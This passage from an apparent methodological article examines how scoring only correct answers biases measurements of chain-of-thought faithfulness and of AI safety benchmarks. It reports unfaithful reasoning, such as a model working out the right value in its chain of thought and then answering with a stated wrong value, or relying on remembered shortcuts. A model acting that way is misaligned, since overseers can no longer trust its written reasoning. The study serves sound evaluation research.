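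To concentrate on unfaithful reasoning, Arcuschin and colleagues kept only correct answers, because the same leap in a wrong answer might have been an ordinary mistake. This left between 41 and 172 of the 215 problems, depending on the model, so the six models' rates are based on different sets of problems.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, excluded wrong answers for a different reason. They inserted an error into a reasoning chain, made the model continue from there and checked whether its answer became wrong. This test only works if the original answer was right. They also excluded chains of fewer than three steps, which left 7,691 of 11,390 questions.

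*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) reviews 18 papers on faithfulness and related topics to see which answers each analysis counts. The Putnam analysis and another on the importance of individual reasoning steps use only correct answers. Other papers use different criteria, such as keeping only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, or only cases where a hint changed the answer. Some use correct answers only to choose training examples, which does not restrict which answers count toward the final score. Pan and Pan chose the papers to compare methods, so the review does not show how common each kind of selection is.

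### An experiment that also scores wrong answers

Pan and Pan use arithmetic tasks in which later steps depend on earlier results. For example, a task might be to add 4 and 3, double the result and subtract 5, which gives 9. They then replace an intermediate result with a new value, say 10 instead of 7, and a program calculates the new answer, 15. They count the model as faithful if it gives 15. A model that copied the old answer would still give 9. The test works whether or not the model solved the original task.

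The measure is indirect, however, because the model gets the edited task in a fresh prompt, and the chain it wrote for the original task is left unchanged. An arithmetic slip on the edited task counts as unfaithful, so arithmetic skill alone could make correctness and measured faithfulness correlate. Skill is probably not the only influence, since qwen3.8-max solved all 20 of its original tasks but only 12 of the edited ones. The results are better evidence of how selection affects a score than of how faithful these models are.

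### The formula for the gap

Let A be 1 if the response is faithful and 0 if it isn't, and let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. E[A] is the average of A, which is the share of all responses that are faithful. E[C] is the correctness rate, and E[AC] is the joint rate, because the product AC is 1 only when both are 1. The faithful share among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C], so

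gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A] × E[C]) / E[C]

= Cov(A, C) / P(C)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when responses are both faithful and correct more often than they would be by chance. The formula holds regardless of why this happens.

GLM-5.3 was correct on 515 of 1,000 tasks, faithful on 507 and both on 299. If correctness and faithfulness were unrelated, it would have been both on about 261 tasks. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.261 = 0.038, and dividing by 0.515 gives a gap of 7.4 percentage points.

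The same gap can be written in a way that is easier to interpret:

gap = share of wrong answers × (faithful share among correct answers − faithful share among wrong answers)

For GLM-5.3, this is 48.5% × (58.1% − 42.9%), again 7.4 points. The gap is zero if every answer is correct, since the selection then removes nothing. It is also zero if correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be faithful, and negative if wrong answers are more often faithful than correct ones.

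For safety, let S be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Then

conditional safety rate − unconditional safety rate = Cov(S, C) / P(C)

### Difficulty confounding

A gap can arise because hard tasks lower both correctness and faithfulness. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and that correctness and faithfulness are unrelated within each group.

| | Correct | Faithful | Correct and faithful |
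|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy tasks | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| 100 hard tasks | 30 | 40 | 12 |
| All 200 tasks | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 84 |

The model is faithful on 60% of all tasks but on 70% of those it solves (84 of 120). This difference reflects difficulty confounding, since three quarters of the solved tasks are easy, compared with half of the benchmark.

If the model were faithful on 40 easy tasks and 80 hard ones instead, the rate among correct answers would be 50%, and the gap would be −10 points. The evidence on which pattern to expect is mixed. Jia and Mu found that Gemma-2-9B followed an inserted error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 40.9% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. Human annotators found fewer such cases on the harder set than the automatic labels did, but the rate was still higher than on school mathematics. The written chain therefore had more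 influence on the harder tasks. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model can't do long calculations without writing down intermediate results, which is a reason to expect this pattern.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when two experts labelled reasoning chains by visible signs such as skipped steps. On a set of logic questions, they labelled 18% of the chains for easy questions unfaithful, compared with 38% for hard ones. The two studies measure different things, so difficulty may raise or lower a faithfulness score depending on the test.

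### Collider bias

A gap can also arise among tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose a model relies on its written reasoning for half of 100 tasks and, independently, has a shortcut, such as a remembered answer, for half of them. It answers a task correctly if at least one of these conditions holds.

| | Has a shortcut | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Relies on its reasoning** | 25 correct | 25 correct |
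| **Does not rely on it** | 25 correct | 25 wrong |

Across all 100 tasks, the model relies on its reasoning 50% of the time, whether or not there is a shortcut. Among the 75 correct answers, it does so 67% of the time. Selecting only correct answers also creates a correlation between reasoning and shortcuts. Every correct answer without a shortcut came from reasoning, but only half of those with a shortcut involved it. Statisticians call correctness a collider because it has two separate causes, and they call the distortion from selecting on it collider bias.

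Such shortcuts do occur. In one example from *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, a model used a remembered fact instead of the document and still answered correctly. Of the reasoning chains with at least one step unfaithful to the document, 49.5% ended in the right answer.

### Results for four models

Four models made mistakes on the original arithmetic tasks, and all four had a positive gap. The column for wrong answers comes from the published counts.

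| Model | Tasks | Correct | Faithful, all answers | Faithful, correct answers | Faithful, wrong answers | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 42.9% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 47.1% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 50.7% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

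The intervals for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 include zero, so those runs alone do not establish a gap. GLM-5.2's gap is small partly because only 21% of its answers were wrong. Its correct answers were still 7.5 percentage points more likely to be faithful than its wrong ones.

Pan and Pan also combined the four models, comparing correct and wrong answers within each one. The odds of a faithful response were 1.7 times as high for correct answers as for wrong ones (pooled odds ratio 1.70). The association remained statistically significant without GLM-5.3, the largest run, though the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.025). Dropping GLM-5.3's missing and unreadable responses, which count as unfaithful in the table, reduced its gap only from 7.4 to 7.1 points.

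To see how much of the gap is associated with difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the tasks by the number of operations an evaluator could edit. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the tasks with one editable operation and 30% of those with eleven. They then split the covariance into a between-group part, calculated from each group's average correctness and faithfulness, and a within-group part. The between-group part accounts for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap (interval 27% to 69%), or 3.1 of the 7.4 points.

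This percentage does not measure how much of the gap is caused by difficulty. The number of operations is only a rough guide to difficulty, and faithfulness did not fall steadily as that number rose: it was 92% with one operation, 38% with three and 55% with eleven. When Pan and Pan grouped the same responses by how far the edit moved the right answer, that grouping accounted for 26.6% of the gap. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, operation count accounted for 21.9% of the gap, but the interval was wide enough to include zero.

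The experiment neither confirms nor rules out collider bias. Each task included a planted reference answer, which was often right. A detector found no language model using it under neutral wording, but the detector misses models that silently copy a correct reference answer. A simple model of the shortcut mechanism also fits the results badly, predicting a gap of 47.7 points for GLM-5.3.

A small follow-up shows another danger of keeping only correct answers. Pan and Pan told several models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on all 12 such tasks and got every one wrong. In one typical case, it worked out the right value in its chain of thought and then gave the stated one as its answer. A study restricted to correct answers would discard all 12 tasks, although a faithfulness test is supposed to find this mismatch between reasoning and answer.

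### Can selection reverse a ranking?

Pan and Pan derived a condition under which selection reverses the ranking of two models. Let L be a model's chance of a correct answer when it relies on its reasoning, divided by its chance when it does not. Then

odds of reliance among correct answers = odds of reliance among all answers × L

A model that relies less on its reasoning can therefore rank higher among correct answers if its L is sufficiently larger. Their example assumes two imaginary models that succeed 0.1% of the time with reasoning alone, 80% with a shortcut alone, 100% with both and 5% with neither. The accuracy row follows from these assumptions.

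| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on its reasoning | 45% | 70% |
| Has a shortcut | 90% | 1% |
| Answers correctly | 80% | 2.5% |
| Relies on its reasoning, among correct answers | 50% | 31% |

B relies on its reasoning more often, but A looks more faithful when only correct answers are counted. The example is extreme, since B solves one task in 40. Pan and Pan simulated 39,999 versions of A, and 40.6% of them produced a reversal. When they raised the success rate of reasoning alone to 5%, the share fell to 3.6%, and at 10% only three versions produced one.

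They derived and simulated this result but did not test it on real models. In the arithmetic results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro does drop from first place on all answers to third on correct ones, but the top three on correct answers are within one point of each other, so chance could easily explain the change.

### Evidence from ordinary questions

All the positive gaps above come from arithmetic questions. With the human labels from Shen and colleagues, we can calculate a gap for questions on logic, facts, mathematics and biology.

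| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 605 | 185 | 76.6% |
| Wrong answers | 189 | 204 | 48.1% |
| All answers | 794 | 389 | 67.1% |

The gap is 9.5 points. These totals combine four models and four sets of questions, so part of the gap may come from models or subjects that score well on both properties. The annotators may also have judged a chain more harshly when it ended in a wrong answer.

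*RFEval* (2026) found no clear link between accuracy and faithfulness after adjusting for differences between models and tasks (a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31). That analysis compares average scores for combinations of model and task, so individual correct answers could still be more faithful than wrong ones.

### Is an incorrect answer safe?

Pan and Pan advise evaluators to score every answer when the test allows it. When it doesn't, they advise stating that the score covers only correct answers, and giving both rates if evaluators can estimate both. Some tests of faithfulness make it easy to score every answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts a chain as faithful if it acknowledges a hint in the prompt, which a reader can check without knowing the right answer. But even in the arithmetic experiment, Pan and Pan consider the scores on wrong answers ambiguous, because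 a model that failed the original task may pass the edited one by coincidence.

The advice also applies well to agents that take actions. An office agent that emails a password to a stranger has leaked it, whether or not it finishes the task. In Singapore's June tests, Agent A was fully safe in 35% of its correct runs and 66% of its incorrect ones, a selection gap of −14 points. The agent leaked information in some of the incorrect runs and genuinely held back in others, although some were probably safe only because it stopped early.

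Some incorrect programs can also be meaningfully judged secure or insecure. A web application that returns the wrong error message fails a functional test, but people can still use it and attackers can still break into it. Difficulty confounding can also occur here, if complicated features are harder both to get working and to secure. A form of collider bias is possible too, because an agent can solve a coding task by writing the feature itself or by finding the official fix online.

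Programs that do not run are hard to label as safe or unsafe. Asking whether they would have been secure if they had worked is like asking about a dead patient's quality of life, the problem behind principal strata. The evaluator has to choose a label, and the choice can determine the gap. In the earlier invented example of 100 programs, 30 are correct and safe, 30 are correct and unsafe, and 40 do nothing. The conditional safety rate is 50% however the evaluator labels those 40.

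| Treatment of the 40 programs that do nothing | Safety rate over all scored programs | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 70% | −20 points |
| Count them as unsafe | 30% | +20 points |
| Leave them out | 50% | 0 |

The programs are identical in all three rows. In the arithmetic experiment, scoring every answer removes the selection because the edited task has a right answer even when the model failed the original task. For programs that do nothing, scoring every answer only replaces the selection with a labelling decision.

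## What the cases share, and which rates to report

The table below compares the seven cases. In the last column, "yes" means that the joint and conditional rates rank at least two systems differently. For the reasoning study, the column compares the rate among correct answers with the rate among all answers.

| Case | Answers the conditional rate counts | Answers it leaves out | Can an evaluator judge safety on those? | Correctness | Did the order change? |
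|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+ | Programs that pass the unit tests | Programs that fail | Poorly, since an empty program looks secure | SVEN lowered it from 50% to 43% | Not for SVEN, but yes for MuCoLA |
| Six security methods on five models | Programs that pass the unit tests | Programs that fail | Poorly, for the same reason | SafeCoder lowered it by 1 to 27 points | Yes, in 6 of 30 comparisons |
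| SusVibes | Features that pass the functional tests | Features that fail | Partly | 18% to 57% across four models in SWE-agent | Yes |
| BaxBench | Applications that pass the functional tests | Applications that fail | Often, since exploits can still run | Security requirements cost 5 applications of 28 in each run | Yes, in two of three runs |
| PhoneSafety | Actions relevant to the risk | Actions that do nothing useful | No, since the agent made no relevant choice | Relevant actions in 29% to 73% of cases | Yes |
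| Singapore and Korea, June 2026 | Runs that meet every correctness criterion | All other runs | Yes, if the agent reached the risky step | 47% to 66% | No |
| Faithful reasoning | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Yes, since the edited task has a known answer | 48% to 79% | Only by margins that chance could explain |

Whenever the joint and conditional rates ranked two systems differently, the system with the higher conditional rate did fewer of the tasks or, in PhoneSafety, took fewer relevant actions. This follows because the joint rate is the product of the correctness rate and the conditional rate, so a system with a lower conditional rate can have the higher joint rate only if its lead in correctness is large enough to compensate. No system had a large enough lead in the June office tests. In Korea's runs, Agent A was correct 1.1 times as often as Agent B, but B's conditional rate was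 2.1 times A's, so B had the higher joint rate as well.

A modest loss of correctness is enough when the conditional rates are close, as with CoSec. The loss can have several causes. On BaxBench, it came partly from tests that reject strict code. On SusVibes, when the agent first had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, it failed some tasks it had solved correctly and securely with the general reminder. The random token scores in *DeepGuard* lowered correctness and raised the conditional rate without producing more usable programs.

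Leaving out incorrect answers can make a system look better or worse. It raised GLM-5.3's faithfulness score by 7.4 points and lowered Agent A's safety rate in Singapore's June tests by 14 points, so no standard correction could cover both cases.

### A bad system for every rate

Consider four invented systems, each with 100 tasks.

| | Does nothing | Solves five easy tasks | Capable, often unsafe | Careful, less capable |
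|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | 0 | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| Correct and unsafe | 0 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| No useful answer, counted as safe | 100 | 95 | 0 | 40 |
| Correctness rate | 0% | 5% | 100% | 60% |
| Unconditional safety rate | 100% | 100% | 60% | 95% |
| Joint rate | 0% | 5% | 60% | 55% |
| Conditional safety rate | Undefined | 100% | 60% | 92% |
| Unsafe-success rate | 0% | 0% | 40% | 5% |

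Most people would choose the careful system, but it does not rank first on any of the five rates. The system that does nothing gets perfect scores on unconditional safety and unsafe successes. The system that solves five easy tasks gets a perfect conditional rate. The capable system has the highest correctness and joint rates, although it gives its users eight times as many unsafe solutions as the careful system does.

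Real systems have produced results close to those in the first two columns. In the robot tests by Luo and colleagues, GR00T N1.7 had the lowest violation rate of the four models, 39%, on tasks where the danger lies in the state in which the robot leaves the scene. But it completed only 11% of all tasks, and only 2% safely, and they suspect that it rarely reached the final placement. With DeepGuard, StarCoder2-3B had a conditional rate of 100% on weaknesses outside DeepGuard's training data, but 64% of the programs did not work.

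Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, similarly point out that GPT-5 may score as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

### How much harm changes the ranking

The joint rate counts an unsafe success the same as a failure. Whether that matters depends on how much harm an unsafe success does. On SusVibes, using SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of the tasks securely and 45.2% insecurely, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6.5% securely and 11.8% insecurely. Claude had the higher joint rate, but it also produced almost four times as many insecure solutions.

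Suppose a secure working solution does one unit of good, an insecure one that the developer accepts does h units of harm, and an incorrect one costs nothing. The average value per task is then

V = P(correct and safe) − h × P(correct and unsafe)

Per 100 tasks, Claude's value is 11.8 − 45.2h and Gemini's is 6.5 − 11.8h. Claude is the better choice when

11.8 − 45.2h > 6.5 − 11.8h

5.3 > 33.4h

h < 0.16

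So Claude is better only if the harm from an accepted insecure solution is less than about a sixth of the benefit from a secure one. That might be true for a throwaway script, but it probably isn't for a login page on a public website.

The threshold is imprecise. It would fall to 0.11 if three of Gemini's insecure solutions had been secure. The same comparison gives 0.13 in OpenHands and 0.08 in Claude Code, the other two frameworks that Zhao and colleagues tested.

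A developer can also use neither agent and write the code by hand, which has a value of zero. Claude's value falls below zero once h passes 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's once h passes 0.55. With only these two agents available, Claude is best up to 0.16, Gemini 2.5 Pro is best from there to 0.55, and writing the code by hand is best beyond that. Gemini 3 Pro solved 12.9% of the tasks securely and 24.2% insecurely, so it beats Claude at any h and beats Gemini 2.5 Pro when h is below about 0.52.

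Writing C for the correctness rate and q for the conditional rate, the value splits into two factors:

V = C × (q − h × (1 − q))

The bracket is the average value of one accepted solution. It is positive when h is less than q/(1 − q), so the conditional rate alone determines whether the agent is worth using. The correctness rate determines how much good or harm the agent does, so an agent with a poor conditional rate does more harm as its correctness rate rises.

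Failures usually cost something too, and an incorrect answer can also be dangerous. The general score puts a weight on each cell of the table:

V = P(correct and safe) − h × P(correct and unsafe) − k × P(incorrect and safe) − m × P(incorrect and unsafe)

For an office agent that emails a password to a stranger, m may be as large as h. The published SusVibes totals don't separate incorrect solutions into secure and insecure ones, so the calculation must use the same penalty for both (k = m). Claude is then better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when h < 0.16 + 1.16k. If the penalty for a failed attempt is a tenth of the value of a secure solution, the threshold rises from 0.16 to about 0.27, because Gemini fails much more often.

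Some familiar rates are special cases of this score. Setting h, k and m to zero gives the joint rate. Setting h to −1 and the other two to zero gives the correctness rate, in which an unsafe success is worth as much as a safe one. An evaluator who reports only the joint rate has therefore implicitly set h to zero.

The simpler score, which counts failures as zero, also helps in deciding what to do about a reversal. When one option has both fewer safe successes and fewer unsafe successes than the other, the two score equally if h is the difference in their joint rates divided by the difference in their unsafe-success rates.

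| More cautious option | Compared with | Safe successes lost | Unsafe successes avoided | Better if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security requirements, three BaxBench runs | No reminder | 2.4 points | 15.5 points | 0.15 |
| DeepGuard without the stability loss | Full DeepGuard | 7.7 points | 4.8 points | 1.6 |
| SafeCoder | Original Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 16.9 points | 10.1 points | 1.7 |
| MuCoLA | Constrained beam sampling | 20.0 points | 4.8 points | 4.2 |

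All four cases are reversals, but they call for different decisions. The security requirements are worth having even if an insecure application does fairly little harm. MuCoLA is worth using only if an insecure program does more than four times as much harm as a secure one does good. Someone who is that worried about security might do better to write the program by hand. The BaxBench figure is the least certain of the four, since the loss is only two applications out of 84.

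No benchmark can supply h, and h differs between weaknesses. A page that reveals which usernames exist is less serious than one that exposes the database. Yu and colleagues recommend grading severity on a justified scale, as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System does for software flaws, and multiplying failure rates by how often the situation arises in real use. In their illustration, two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

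### Matching the rate to the question

A developer who runs functional tests and keeps what passes needs the conditional rate, but how to average it depends on what the developer does after a failure. Someone who tries each task once and gives up on failures needs the pooled ratio, because tasks the model often solves supply most of the accepted code. Someone who retries every task until a solution passes ends up with one solution per task, and so needs the average over tasks. In the earlier example with tasks A and B, 75% of the code the single-try developer accepts is secure, compared with 65% for the persistent one, assuming later attempts are like earlier ones. Tasks the model never solves belong in neither figure, so the zero rule in CodeGuard+ does not fit either developer.

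Evaluators should compare joint rates to find out whether an intervention produces more usable safe work, because an intervention cannot raise a joint rate by making correct answers wrong. They should also count the tasks gained and lost.

The number of successful but unsafe results is the unsafe-success rate multiplied by the number of attempts. A safer model can therefore do more total harm if people use it more. For systems that act directly, such as the robots that Luo and colleagues tested, this figure understates the harm, because failed runs also cause damage.

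Whether a model is disposed to act safely is harder to measure, and no rate from a single test can establish it. A conditional rate is a reasonable start when the system does most of the tasks, but even strong phone agents often don't. On the 102 PhoneSafety screens where both the safe and the unsafe action are taps, Gemini, Claude and Seed had conditional rates of 82% to 89%, but they did nothing useful in 37% to 44% of cases. Better evidence comes from comparing systems on the tasks they both solve, pairing each harmful task with a harmless version, and retesting a system once it has become more capable. Unsafe choices and inability also need different repairs. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent that reaches the right button but makes the unsafe choice needs better judgment, while one that can't find the button needs better perception or control.

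### Comparing interventions at equal capability

If two systems have the same correctness rate C, all three safety rates rank them in the same order. The joint rate is C × q and the unsafe-success rate is C × (1 − q), where q is the conditional rate, so the system with the higher q also has the higher joint rate and the lower unsafe-success rate.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) propose a comparison of this kind in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Several methods are meant to prevent this, but their inventors tested them with different training settings, dangerous requests and judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should set a capability goal, such as accuracy on school mathematics, choose each method's settings to meet it, and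 only then compare safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried this with SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. SafeLoRA then adjusts those numbers where they would move the model too far from its safety training. The researchers trained four small open models on tasks with checkable answers and gave them 1,840 dangerous requests. Another model, Llama Guard, judged which responses were harmful.

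The LoRA results come from the most accurate version of each model. The SafeLoRA results come from both the most accurate and the least harmful version. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful responses.

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, least harmful | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Llama-8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
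| Llama-1B, science | 55.4%, 10.8% | 46.3%, 6.0% | 47.4%, 8.3% |
| Qwen-4B, school mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Qwen-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

The first row is the best argument for the proposal. The least harmful version of SafeLoRA cuts harmful responses by almost two thirds but loses 19 points of accuracy. The most accurate version is within a point of LoRA's accuracy and still cuts harmful responses by more than half, so most of the safety gain did not require the loss of accuracy. In the science results for the same model, however, the most accurate version of SafeLoRA was less accurate and more harmful than LoRA.

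Choosing the most accurate version of each method does not make the accuracies equal. For Llama-1B on science, they differ by 8 points, and the method with the lower rate of harmful responses may have achieved it by giving up accuracy. A stricter comparison would run each method at several strengths and compare the versions whose accuracy matches. Most methods have a setting that could be varied for this, such as the weight of the stability loss in DeepGuard.

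Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured accuracy and safety on different questions, so nobody can fill in the four cells or calculate a joint rate from their results. Matching models' accuracy on one task also doesn't guarantee that they can still do another. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of the Qwen models answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless answers unsafe. These judgments may partly explain why Qwen-4B's share of harmful responses rose from 27% to 49% after LoRA training on multiple-choice questions. The usual error in coding benchmarks is the opposite, counting broken output as safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring how coherent the responses are.

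Two systems with equal correctness on the same benchmark may solve different tasks, so matching systems on capability complements a comparison on shared tasks but doesn't replace it.

### What to report

A good report names one primary metric, chosen before the experiment. For an intervention on code or agents, the best choice is usually the joint rate, or the weighted score if the evaluators can agree on h. Farinha chose the joint rate in advance for DualGauge and set a limit of 5 points on the acceptable loss of correctness. Correctness fell by 8.5 points, and because Farinha had stated the limit beforehand, readers can see that the intervention missed it. However, Farinha kept the record of these choices, and a public registry would be more convincing. Pan and Pan took a similar precaution by naming one combined test as their main result and treating the results for single models as descriptive.

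Planning an evaluation also includes choosing enough tasks. Farinha's 28 BaxBench scenarios were far too few to reliably detect a 12.5-point improvement. If the joint outcome differed on the same proportion of tasks as in the direct-call run (11 of 28), an 80% chance of detecting that improvement would require about 195 tasks, according to the usual formula for paired yes-or-no results.

After the experiment, the most useful thing to publish is the count in each of the four cells for every system. All five rates and any weighted score follow from these counts. For DualGauge they are:

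| 59 tasks | No requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | 12 | 18 |
| Correct and unsafe | 13 | 2 |
| Incorrect and safe | 14 | 28 |
| Incorrect and unsafe | 20 | 11 |

Answers that don't belong in any cell, such as programs that never ran or exploits that never finished, should have their own row. If the evaluator must assign them to a cell, the report should give the result both ways, as Pan and Pan did for missing and unreadable answers.

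These totals don't show what happened to individual tasks, so the report should also say how many tasks changed in each direction. On DualGauge, 4 tasks became correct and 9 stopped being correct, 23 became safe and 3 stopped being safe, and 8 became both while 2 stopped being both. A full matrix of outcomes before and after, like the one for SusVibes, is better still. It separates the tasks that were fixed from those that were broken, and it lets readers calculate the safe share among tasks solved both times. Zhao and colleagues add a useful measure of a prompt's downside, which is the share of tasks it got wrong among those that other prompts solved correctly and securely.

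A report should give any conditional rate with its numerator and denominator, such as 18 of 20, and with the averaging rule. If the rate is an average over tasks, readers also need the number of tasks with no correct answer. When there are no correct answers, the rate is undefined and the report should leave it blank, because a zero would look like proof of unsafe behaviour. Tang and colleagues leave the rate blank for AutoGLM on the 102 screens where it took no relevant action.

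An evaluation should give intervals for each system's rate and for the difference between two systems, and the interval for the difference should account for both systems answering the same tasks. When a model writes many answers per task, the calculation has to treat the task as the unit. The *DeepGuard* tests produced 1,700 programs per method from only 17 tasks, so an interval that treated the programs as independent would be far too narrow. One solution is to resample whole tasks with replacement and recalculate the difference each time. Pan and Pan did this 10,000 times for their selection gaps.

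Such reporting is still uncommon. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or only on the share of answers that pass or fail. Almost all (94%) mention uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer, and most report single figures without intervals. Only about a third specify which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an observed frequency instead of a probability of harm, and adding a safety margin before applying it to real use. They also ask evaluators to record the exact model version, the date of access, the settings, the random seeds and the judge's full instructions, since small changes to a prompt can alter the safety labels. None of their ten recommendations covers whether the safe answers did the task.
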